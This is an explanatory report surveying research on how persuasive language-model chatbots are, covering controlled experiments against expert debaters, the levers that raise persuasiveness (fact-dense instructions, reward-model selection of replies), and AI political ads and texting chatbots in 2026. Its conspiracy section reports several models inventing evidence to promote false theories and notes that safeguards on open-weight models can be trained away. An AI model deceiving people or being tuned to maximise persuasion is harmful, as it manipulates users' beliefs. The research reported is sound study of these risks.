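Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) screened 112 records for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and kept seven studies that compared language models directly with people, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons in total. They converted each comparison to Hedges' *g*, which is the model's average effect minus the humans' average effect, divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The average *g* was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. In the invented car-ban study, where the standard deviation was 28 points, a *g* of 0.02 would put the model about half a point ahead.

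Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They looked for causes in the choice of model, the subject, and whether people read one message or had a conversation. None of these made a clear difference alone, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. Models did better in conversation than with a single message, and better on health than on politics.

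This formula deserves little weight, as Hölbling and colleagues warn. It has six numbers estimated from only 12 comparisons, so it could easily fit these studies by chance and fail on new ones. It also implies that, with the other factors held constant, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the more capable GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

The average of 0.02 comes from tests of older models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Almost half of the participants came from one study, in which a chatbot did no better than human campaign messages.

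Several members of that study's team then ran a similar test with newer models and got a different result. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The video estimate came from the earlier study because a technical fault had left the new video blank.

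These are large effects, and they count people who changed their answer. But the researchers measured them immediately afterwards, and the comparison was uneven. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words over seven exchanges and could respond to what people said, while the advocate had a minute at most. The experiment shows that a chatbot can be a better campaign tool than a short video, but not that it argues better than a person would in the same conversation.

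### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., Nature, December 2025) tested chatbots on real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). The researchers told the chatbot to be polite, stick to facts and adapt to each person's stated preferences.

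The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, mostly among people who had initially favored the other candidate. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertising.

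The effects were much larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 national elections, the team ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and the shifts reached about 10 points. In Massachusetts, a chatbot moved opinion on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. Nobody has established why. Most Americans had heard about Trump almost daily for nine years, so there may have been little left for a chatbot to tell them. That would fit the campaign experiments, in which canvassers did better on subjects that voters had rarely discussed.

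About a third of the effect remained when the researchers followed up a month later, which would leave roughly one point for the American candidates. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could bias the result in either direction, because some people may have been on their guard while others may have felt that they had agreed to listen.

This study had no human persuaders either. Its comparison with advertising relies on experiments from other years, and Chen and colleagues object that the participants and settings differed. So by the end of 2025 there was good evidence that chatbots could shift political opinions, but much less evidence that they did it better than a skilled person.

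### AI against champions and professionals

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. Most of its members were from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

The first three experiments concerned ten proposals for British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade mainly by giving information.

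The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the models. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached the semi-finals of a major international competition, and let them choose the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The 19 professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the random laypeople, the top four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

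| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None; £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | Three hours of live practice; £24 an hour plus bonuses | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research; £30 an hour plus bonuses | 8.3 | 4.6 |
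| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight further hours with a coaching tool; same pay | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models produced a shift of about 13 points, making them nearly three times as persuasive as random laypeople and about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters. Their lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and their other leads come from pooled data from three experiments.

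The researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, since averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. None clearly beat the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

AI also won over more opponents. Among people who initially disagreed with a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with one of the human groups. Some of these people would probably have changed their answer without persuasion, particularly if they started close to the middle. The difference between AI and humans, about 16 percentage points, is therefore more informative than the 48%.

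The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. They could pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no improvement.

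### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted one version of the AI to replies of roughly human length and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6.

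The researchers think these results are explained by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, whether or not the claims were true. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect any difference between AI and human persuaders.

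Earlier results fit this explanation fairly well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, and without personal information it did no better than people. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders and wrote about 70 words per question to their 14.

It is still uncertain whether the claims themselves persuaded people. The restriction changed both the speed and the length of the AI's replies. Participants also found the slower version less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to, although their ratings of its arguments fell further. No experiment varied only the number of claims. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,790 conversations from their own experiments and found no link between a chatbot's persuasiveness and how heavily it relied on sources and numbers.

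The human persuaders also worked under restrictions. To keep AI-written text out of the conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste. That would let them make many more claims per minute and might close part of the gap, though nobody has tested this.

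### Charitable donations

The fourth experiment measured behaviour, specifically whether persuasion could get people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI persuader, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

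Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Hackenburg and colleagues call the AI more than three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The estimate of the AI's lead, about 15 pence, is more reliable.

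This result is harder to dismiss than a change in a rating because participants gave up real money, but it may be weaker evidence about fundraising in general. The AI used a strategy that earlier research had suggested would work, while the canvassers had to type, without the voice, face and physical presence that fundraisers can normally use. Participants could also give at most £1, which they had only just received, to a charity that few people dislike.

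### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. For the policy experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions, typically ten months after their conversation.

| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Shift produced by AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Shift produced by humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (plausible range −1.1 to 1.9) |

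About a seventh of AI's original effect remained. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, and AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. They had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, and about a third of the original participants didn't take part. But people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to AI or to humans, so the comparison is probably sound. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, those who had talked to the AI did not donate detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

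The follow-up is evidence that the persuasion was real but weak. If participants had only told the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear, they would have had little reason to remember and repeat it ten months later. But 1.9 points is about the size of the immediate effect that Lin and colleagues found for American presidential candidates, and far less than most people would imagine from the word "brainwashing".

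It is less clear whether 1.9 points would meet the threshold for mass influence. The effect would fall short if 4% of people had moved by about 50 points, but it could meet the threshold if 19% had moved by 10 points and enough of them had started near the middle and changed sides.

These results come from a single conversation of about 15 minutes, and many people use chatbots every day. If each conversation changed people's views slightly but permanently, and the changes added up, a persistent chatbot could reach the threshold for mass influence on a given question. But people might equally stop listening, or have heard all the good arguments by the second conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this open. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude became less persuasive over ten questions, but this is only weak evidence that persuasion fades, because Claude had been misleading people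 about half the time.

### Whether this is superhuman persuasion

In typed conversations between strangers, AI changed opinions more than the most skilled people researchers could recruit. That can fairly be called "superhuman persuasion", but it would be misleading to use the phrase to mean that AI has discovered arguments no human could think of or resist. At a human pace, the AI was only as good as a well-prepared debater. Even at full speed, slightly more than half of the people who started out opposed were not won over.

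The advantage still matters in practice, because no campaign would slow its chatbot down. But an AI that could talk to every voter might matter more to a political party or a government than one that beat a world champion, even if it only equalled an average canvasser.

AI's lead might be smaller in speech. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think, and most people talk several times faster than that. A listener can't take in 300 words at once, so an AI would have to slow down to be understood. If its advantage comes from how much information it gives, that advantage should be smaller over the telephone or on a doorstep. No experiment has yet tested this against skilled human speakers.

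Participants in these experiments had also volunteered for paid online surveys and earned about £12 an hour. Most voters would not give a canvasser 14 minutes. This matters less for chatbots than for campaign text messages, because people already choose to talk to chatbots for that long. But they usually want help with something else, and a chatbot that kept bringing up the minimum wage would soon annoy them.

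All the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend, a doctor or a priest might do much better than a debating champion, because people already trust them. But a chatbot could also earn trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning problems with the same adviser and told them the correct answer after each. Participants followed an AI's advice 83% of the time and another participant's 65% of the time. A record of good advice also increased trust in the AI more than in a human. The human advisers were fellow participants whom nobody had reason to trust, so this doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot's advice to an old friend's.

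How much a person cares about the subject probably matters more than any of this. Hackenburg and colleagues found shifts of about 13 points on policy proposals, while Lin and colleagues found shifts of 2 to 3 points on Harris and Trump. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough, but campaign research suggests the same pattern. None of the experiments tested whether a model could change someone's religion, turn them against their family or get them to give up something they badly wanted to keep.

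The persuaders also had nobody arguing against them, although competition seems to have kept the effects of campaigns and mass media small in open societies. Vargiu and Nai similarly note of the election study that voters normally encounter many conflicting messages and can ignore any source they like. An opponent with an equally good chatbot might cancel out most of the effect, but this wouldn't help if only one side had access to one.

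Belief control would also require persuading people of positions that are hard to argue for, which these experiments didn't test. The debaters picked the positions they thought would be easiest to argue, and the AI then argued for the same ones. A fair trial of belief control would assign positions at random, and many of those would have few good arguments in their favour.

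## What makes a language model persuasive, and does it work for falsehoods too?

AI's lead over debaters and canvassers could have several causes, and a forecast depends on which ones matter most. If persuasiveness came mainly from a model's size, only a few companies would have it, and it would grow as they built larger models. If a sentence of instructions were enough, anyone could make a model persuasive today. The forecast also depends on whether AI can persuade people of falsehoods, because an AI that could persuade them only of true things would be a poor tool for brainwashing.

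### Three experiments on British politics

The largest study of these causes is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025). The researchers had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a position before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

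The study's three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. These add up to 76,977, the figure given in some accounts, but many people took part more than once. The recruitment platform recorded 42,357 different people, which is why other accounts give a figure of about 42,000.

On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The table shows how much each change added.

| Change | Extra shift (points) |
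|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a message written by it | 3.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a message written by it | 2.9 |
| Reward modelling, on open-weight models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward modelling, on commercial models | 0.6 |
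| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and retrain, such as Meta's Llama models.

The advantage of conversation over a single message may not last. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by about 9. But when the researchers contacted people again a month later, the message's effect had fallen to 3.0 points and the conversation's to 3.2. The estimate for the message is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.5 points. Still, forecasters interested in lasting influence should probably give conversation less credit than the immediate results suggest.

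### Larger models

The same group had already studied model size in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024). They had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. They measured size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

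Persuasiveness grew with the logarithm of model size, so going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion would add as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step is far more expensive. The researchers estimated a gain of 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, which is about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln(10)) for each tenfold increase in parameters.

Small models sometimes wrote incoherently or strayed off topic, and once the researchers adjusted for this, they could no longer detect even the modest gain from size. The best models of the time already wrote coherently and stayed on topic, so the researchers expected larger ones to be little more persuasive. However, they tested only single messages from models not trained to persuade.

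The 2025 study found a similar pattern in conversations. It measured size by the computation used in training, and each tenfold increase added 1.59 points to the shift in opinion, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 2.1. The trend starts with very weak models. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, while Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion, moved it by 8.7.

Among commercial models, the trend was too weak to detect. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, by 9.1. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, although outside estimates suggest it was trained with much less computation than either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points. Averaged over all the conditions in that experiment, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, which is more than the 3.2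 points the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this gap to post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model converses. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the two versions being the same size, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. OpenAI presumably wanted a more helpful chatbot. If so, ordinary product development can make a model considerably more persuasive without anyone intending it.

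### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment so that it would imitate them. This did not detectably change how persuasive the model was.

Reward modelling worked better. It had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the change in that person's opinion.
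2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy was the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies every time it was its turn.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose a participant objects that a sugar tax would hurt poor families. The persuading model might write one reply that sympathises, another that describes how the tax money could pay for school meals, and a third that gives figures on diabetes. The reward model then picks the reply it predicts will persuade this person most. This method filters the persuading model's replies without training it.

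Reward modelling raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter.

Another experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got almost the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning the model on persuasive arguments increased the texts' effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added nothing.

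The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained their model on conspiracy websites, so training it on persuasive arguments may mostly have reversed the harm from that first stage. Their last stage also changed the model itself, whereas the Science study chose among the model's replies, and it used far less data than the Science study's 56,283 conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues also found that texts by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with most other research. The Science study deserves much more weight, but neither study shows a reliable way to train a persuasive model.

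### Facts, stories and personal details

Each model in the Science study also received one of eight instructions. The simplest was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, show that similar people agreed, or listen at length before arguing, which canvassers call deep canvassing.

Instructing the model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Storytelling made no difference, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. These methods may still work when people use them. A participant may not feel listened to by a machine, and a model that spends several turns asking questions has fewer left for arguing.

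Across the eight instructions, each extra fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain, and 75% among commercial models. But the claims may not have caused all of the added persuasion, because an instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident.

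Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it and, in later experiments, details such as age, education and party. They also trained models to use this information. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point.

This is surprising, because many people fear that AI will find each person's weak spot, and earlier research gave them some reason to. Dalmiere and colleagues report that Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people and found that ChatGPT's messages worked significantly better when it tailored them to the reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. One possible explanation is that a conversation is already personal, since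 a participant who writes "I'd support this if it didn't raise my rent" has told the model more than it would learn from her age and party.

Tailoring may also matter less when people know little about a subject. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional situation they had no prior knowledge of. The results suggested that they deferred to an AI assistant more than to an expert, even when the assistant knew nothing about them.

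After a year of daily use, a popular chatbot may have a record of someone's worries, friendships and past decisions. None of these studies gave a model a record like that. The Science study is good evidence that a list of nine facts about a voter adds little to a model's persuasiveness, but it is much weaker evidence about how much such a record would add.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But every model in the third experiment became less accurate when instructed to give facts.

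| Model | Shift in opinion (points) | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok 3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% |

In each cell, the first number is the average under the other seven instructions and the second is the result under the instruction to give facts.

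Other comparisons showed the same trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but a smaller share of its claims were accurate. Reward modelling cut the accuracy of the Llama models by about 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning them on persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 points but didn't make them more persuasive.

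The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. Across the study, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Grok 3 made the most claims and the least accurate ones, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. The false claims probably appeared because a model asked for 30 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones and starts making some up.

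The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the model's share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

Finally, they estimated the effect of combining the best model, instruction, training and personal information. The estimated average shift was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who were initially opposed, with 30% of claims inaccurate. But GPT-4.5 reached 15.5 points when instructed to give facts, averaged over conversations with and without the other techniques. Training and personal information therefore seem to add very little to a strong model with the right instruction.

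### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Most of the 707 political issues had no correct answer, so they can't show whether AI persuades people of falsehoods as easily as truths. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

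A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. In three of the experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. This model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The researchers could not tell in either experiment which of the two effects was larger.

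One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence, and the participant's estimate rose to 99%.

In the first two experiments, participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the chatbot that argued against the theories. This may be because they already half believed the theories and the misleading chatbot agreed with them, or perhaps because an invented story can be more interesting than the truth.

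The chatbot produced large changes in belief more often when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The average effects were similar because promoting the theory made many people a little more suspicious, while debunking it led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely.

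The false beliefs were also easy to correct. Right after the experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot went through its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief had reached 99% ended at 10%.

Almost nobody gets a correction like this in real life. It came within minutes, from a chatbot that had read the entire conversation, including the instructions to deceive. The experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot can create false beliefs, but very weak evidence that those beliefs would last without a correction, because the researchers rightly corrected everyone immediately.

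### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but now raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts.

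The instruction didn't remove the effect altogether, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. For example, NASA did erase its original tapes of the first moon landing, but copies of the television broadcast survive. A chatbot could mention the erased tapes and leave out the copies. When the ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations. Checking each claim separately would miss much of this deception.

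The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with their normal safeguards in place. This table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
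| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so participants believed the theory less afterwards. Its developer had evidently made a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. The other three models had effects broadly similar to GPT-4o's. Among them, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, which again suggests that lying more doesn't make a model more persuasive. The gaps between these three are small enough that chance might explain part of them.

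Participants were more careful in public than in private. The researchers asked them to write an imaginary social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say whether they would share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. So people who come to believe a falsehood through a chatbot may still be reluctant to share it.

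Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used AI often were harder to persuade. Politics, age and religion made no reliable difference. The result for frequent users is mildly reassuring, since they would be the main targets of a chatbot that tried to brainwash people. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to use AI, so the kind of person who uses AI often may simply be harder to persuade.

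All the participants started out unsure, so the experiments didn't test whether firm sceptics could be convinced. Convincing a firm sceptic is much harder than moving someone from 50 to 65 on a theory she already half believes.

### Which causes are cheap

Anyone can tell a model to give facts, and the instruction works on any capable model, including open-weight ones. In the first of the Science experiments, Llama 3.1 405B was already about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Safeguards on open-weight models are also a minor obstacle, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a version of Llama that someone else had already altered to refuse less. That version still refused to make texts more persuasive until they trained it on the conspiracy websites.

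Reward modelling is more expensive than the laptop example suggests. The small Llama model needed a reward model made from GPT-4o, which is not open-weight. That reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, which would take about 8,400 hours at nine minutes each. At £12 an hour, the participants' time would cost roughly £100,000. A political party or government could easily afford that, but most individuals could not. The cost would fall to almost nothing if someone published a good reward model.

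Two causes of persuasiveness depend on the leading companies: training computation and whatever OpenAI did to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. Outsiders can't copy undisclosed post-training, but they can use the resulting model for as long as the company lets them.

Model size looks like the least worrying cause of persuasiveness. If the trend of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation held, a thousand times more computation would add about 4.8 points to the 10.6 that the researchers took as typical of leading models in 2025. The total would be 15.4 points, which GPT-4.5 had already reached when instructed to give facts. Far more capable models may not follow this trend, which was already unreliable among commercial models.

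Persuasive chatbots are now cheap enough for a swindler or a small extremist group to run one that lies convincingly, which mainly raises the chance of severe individual harm. It raises the chance of belief control less, because a controller's opponents can use the same techniques. A controller would still need to keep users away from chatbots that correct the false claims, and making a chatbot more persuasive doesn't do that by itself.

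## Have AI persuaders changed many minds outside experiments?

Researchers usually pay people to take part in persuasion experiments. A political campaign, or a government running fake accounts abroad, has to reach people who are busy and may not want to hear from it. So far, little evidence suggests that AI has changed many minds under those conditions. The main exception is a covert experiment on the discussion site Reddit. But most of the evidence comes from campaigns, commentators and firms that sell to campaigns, and would not reveal a small effect.

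### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI advertising was almost new to American politics in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in the 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). By 11 October 2026 the project had found 220 such advertisements costing $137 million. The project later raised its estimate for the midterms to at least $187 million, more than 90% of which supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

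The true total is probably higher. According to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project staff look for disclaimers, news reports and images that seem artificial. They can easily miss an unlabelled advertisement with realistic images, so their list probably overrepresents crude ones. Even so, AI was a small part of the campaign. The $187 million is about 1.7% of the $10.8 billion forecast for all political advertising in the cycle in Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026*.

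Two political strategists were unimpressed with the results. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, told NHPR that the AI advertisements weren't necessarily pivotal, partly because many were absurd. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "definitely not communism". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, found none of the advertisements memorable, though he thought they helped to reinforce a campaign's themes. A Texas programmer remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall any of their messages.

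Many of the Republicans this spending supported lost, but that is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because candidates win and lose for many other reasons and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. In Texas, an advertisement supporting Ken Paxton showed his Republican primary rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary, then lost the general election to James Talarico, whom his side had also attacked with deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people). These two results don't show that AI advertisements work in primaries and fail in general elections.

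Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, suggests a better test, which is to compare the election results with the polls. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, so they should have done better than the polls predicted if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) puts the average error at about 4 points across 27 races for governor and the Senate.

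This test has problems too. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) attributes most of the error to pollsters' models of who would vote, which are unrelated to persuasion. Advertisements that ran over the summer would have moved both the polls and the votes, leaving no gap between them. An error of 4 points could also easily hide the effect of 1.7% of the advertising.

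The midterm advertisements are a poor test of AI persuasion, because AI mostly changed how campaigns produced them. According to IBTimes UK, one advertisement maker said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000. Viewers still see a short video that can't answer their objections, unlike the AI that beat debating champions in experiments.

### Chatbots that text voters

Text-message chatbots are much closer to those experiments. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Campaigns give the chatbot speeches, press releases and other approved material to draw on.

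The best-documented case is the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia. It sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Vector Political, which runs chatbots for Democrats, reported 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, or a little over 1 per 100. Marty Santalucia, one of the firm's partners, told KERA News that 5–10% of people respond. Both rates could be right if voters received several texts each, or if many responses were too short to count as conversations.

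Santalucia told CBS News that 10–20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though an hour of texting can include long silences. Tadepalli presents this figure as if it came from the same campaign as the 1.7%, but it describes Vector's conversations. Santalucia also described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. She knew she was texting a chatbot, so a chatbot can win some people's confidence by text even when they know what it is.

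None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind. Convos, another firm, has its system score each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100 during the conversation. Without a control group, though, a rising score could just mean that the voter was polite. Parsi used his campaign's scores mainly to find people who disagreed with him, then phoned them himself. For now, campaigns seem to value these chatbots at least as much for learning what voters think as for persuading them.

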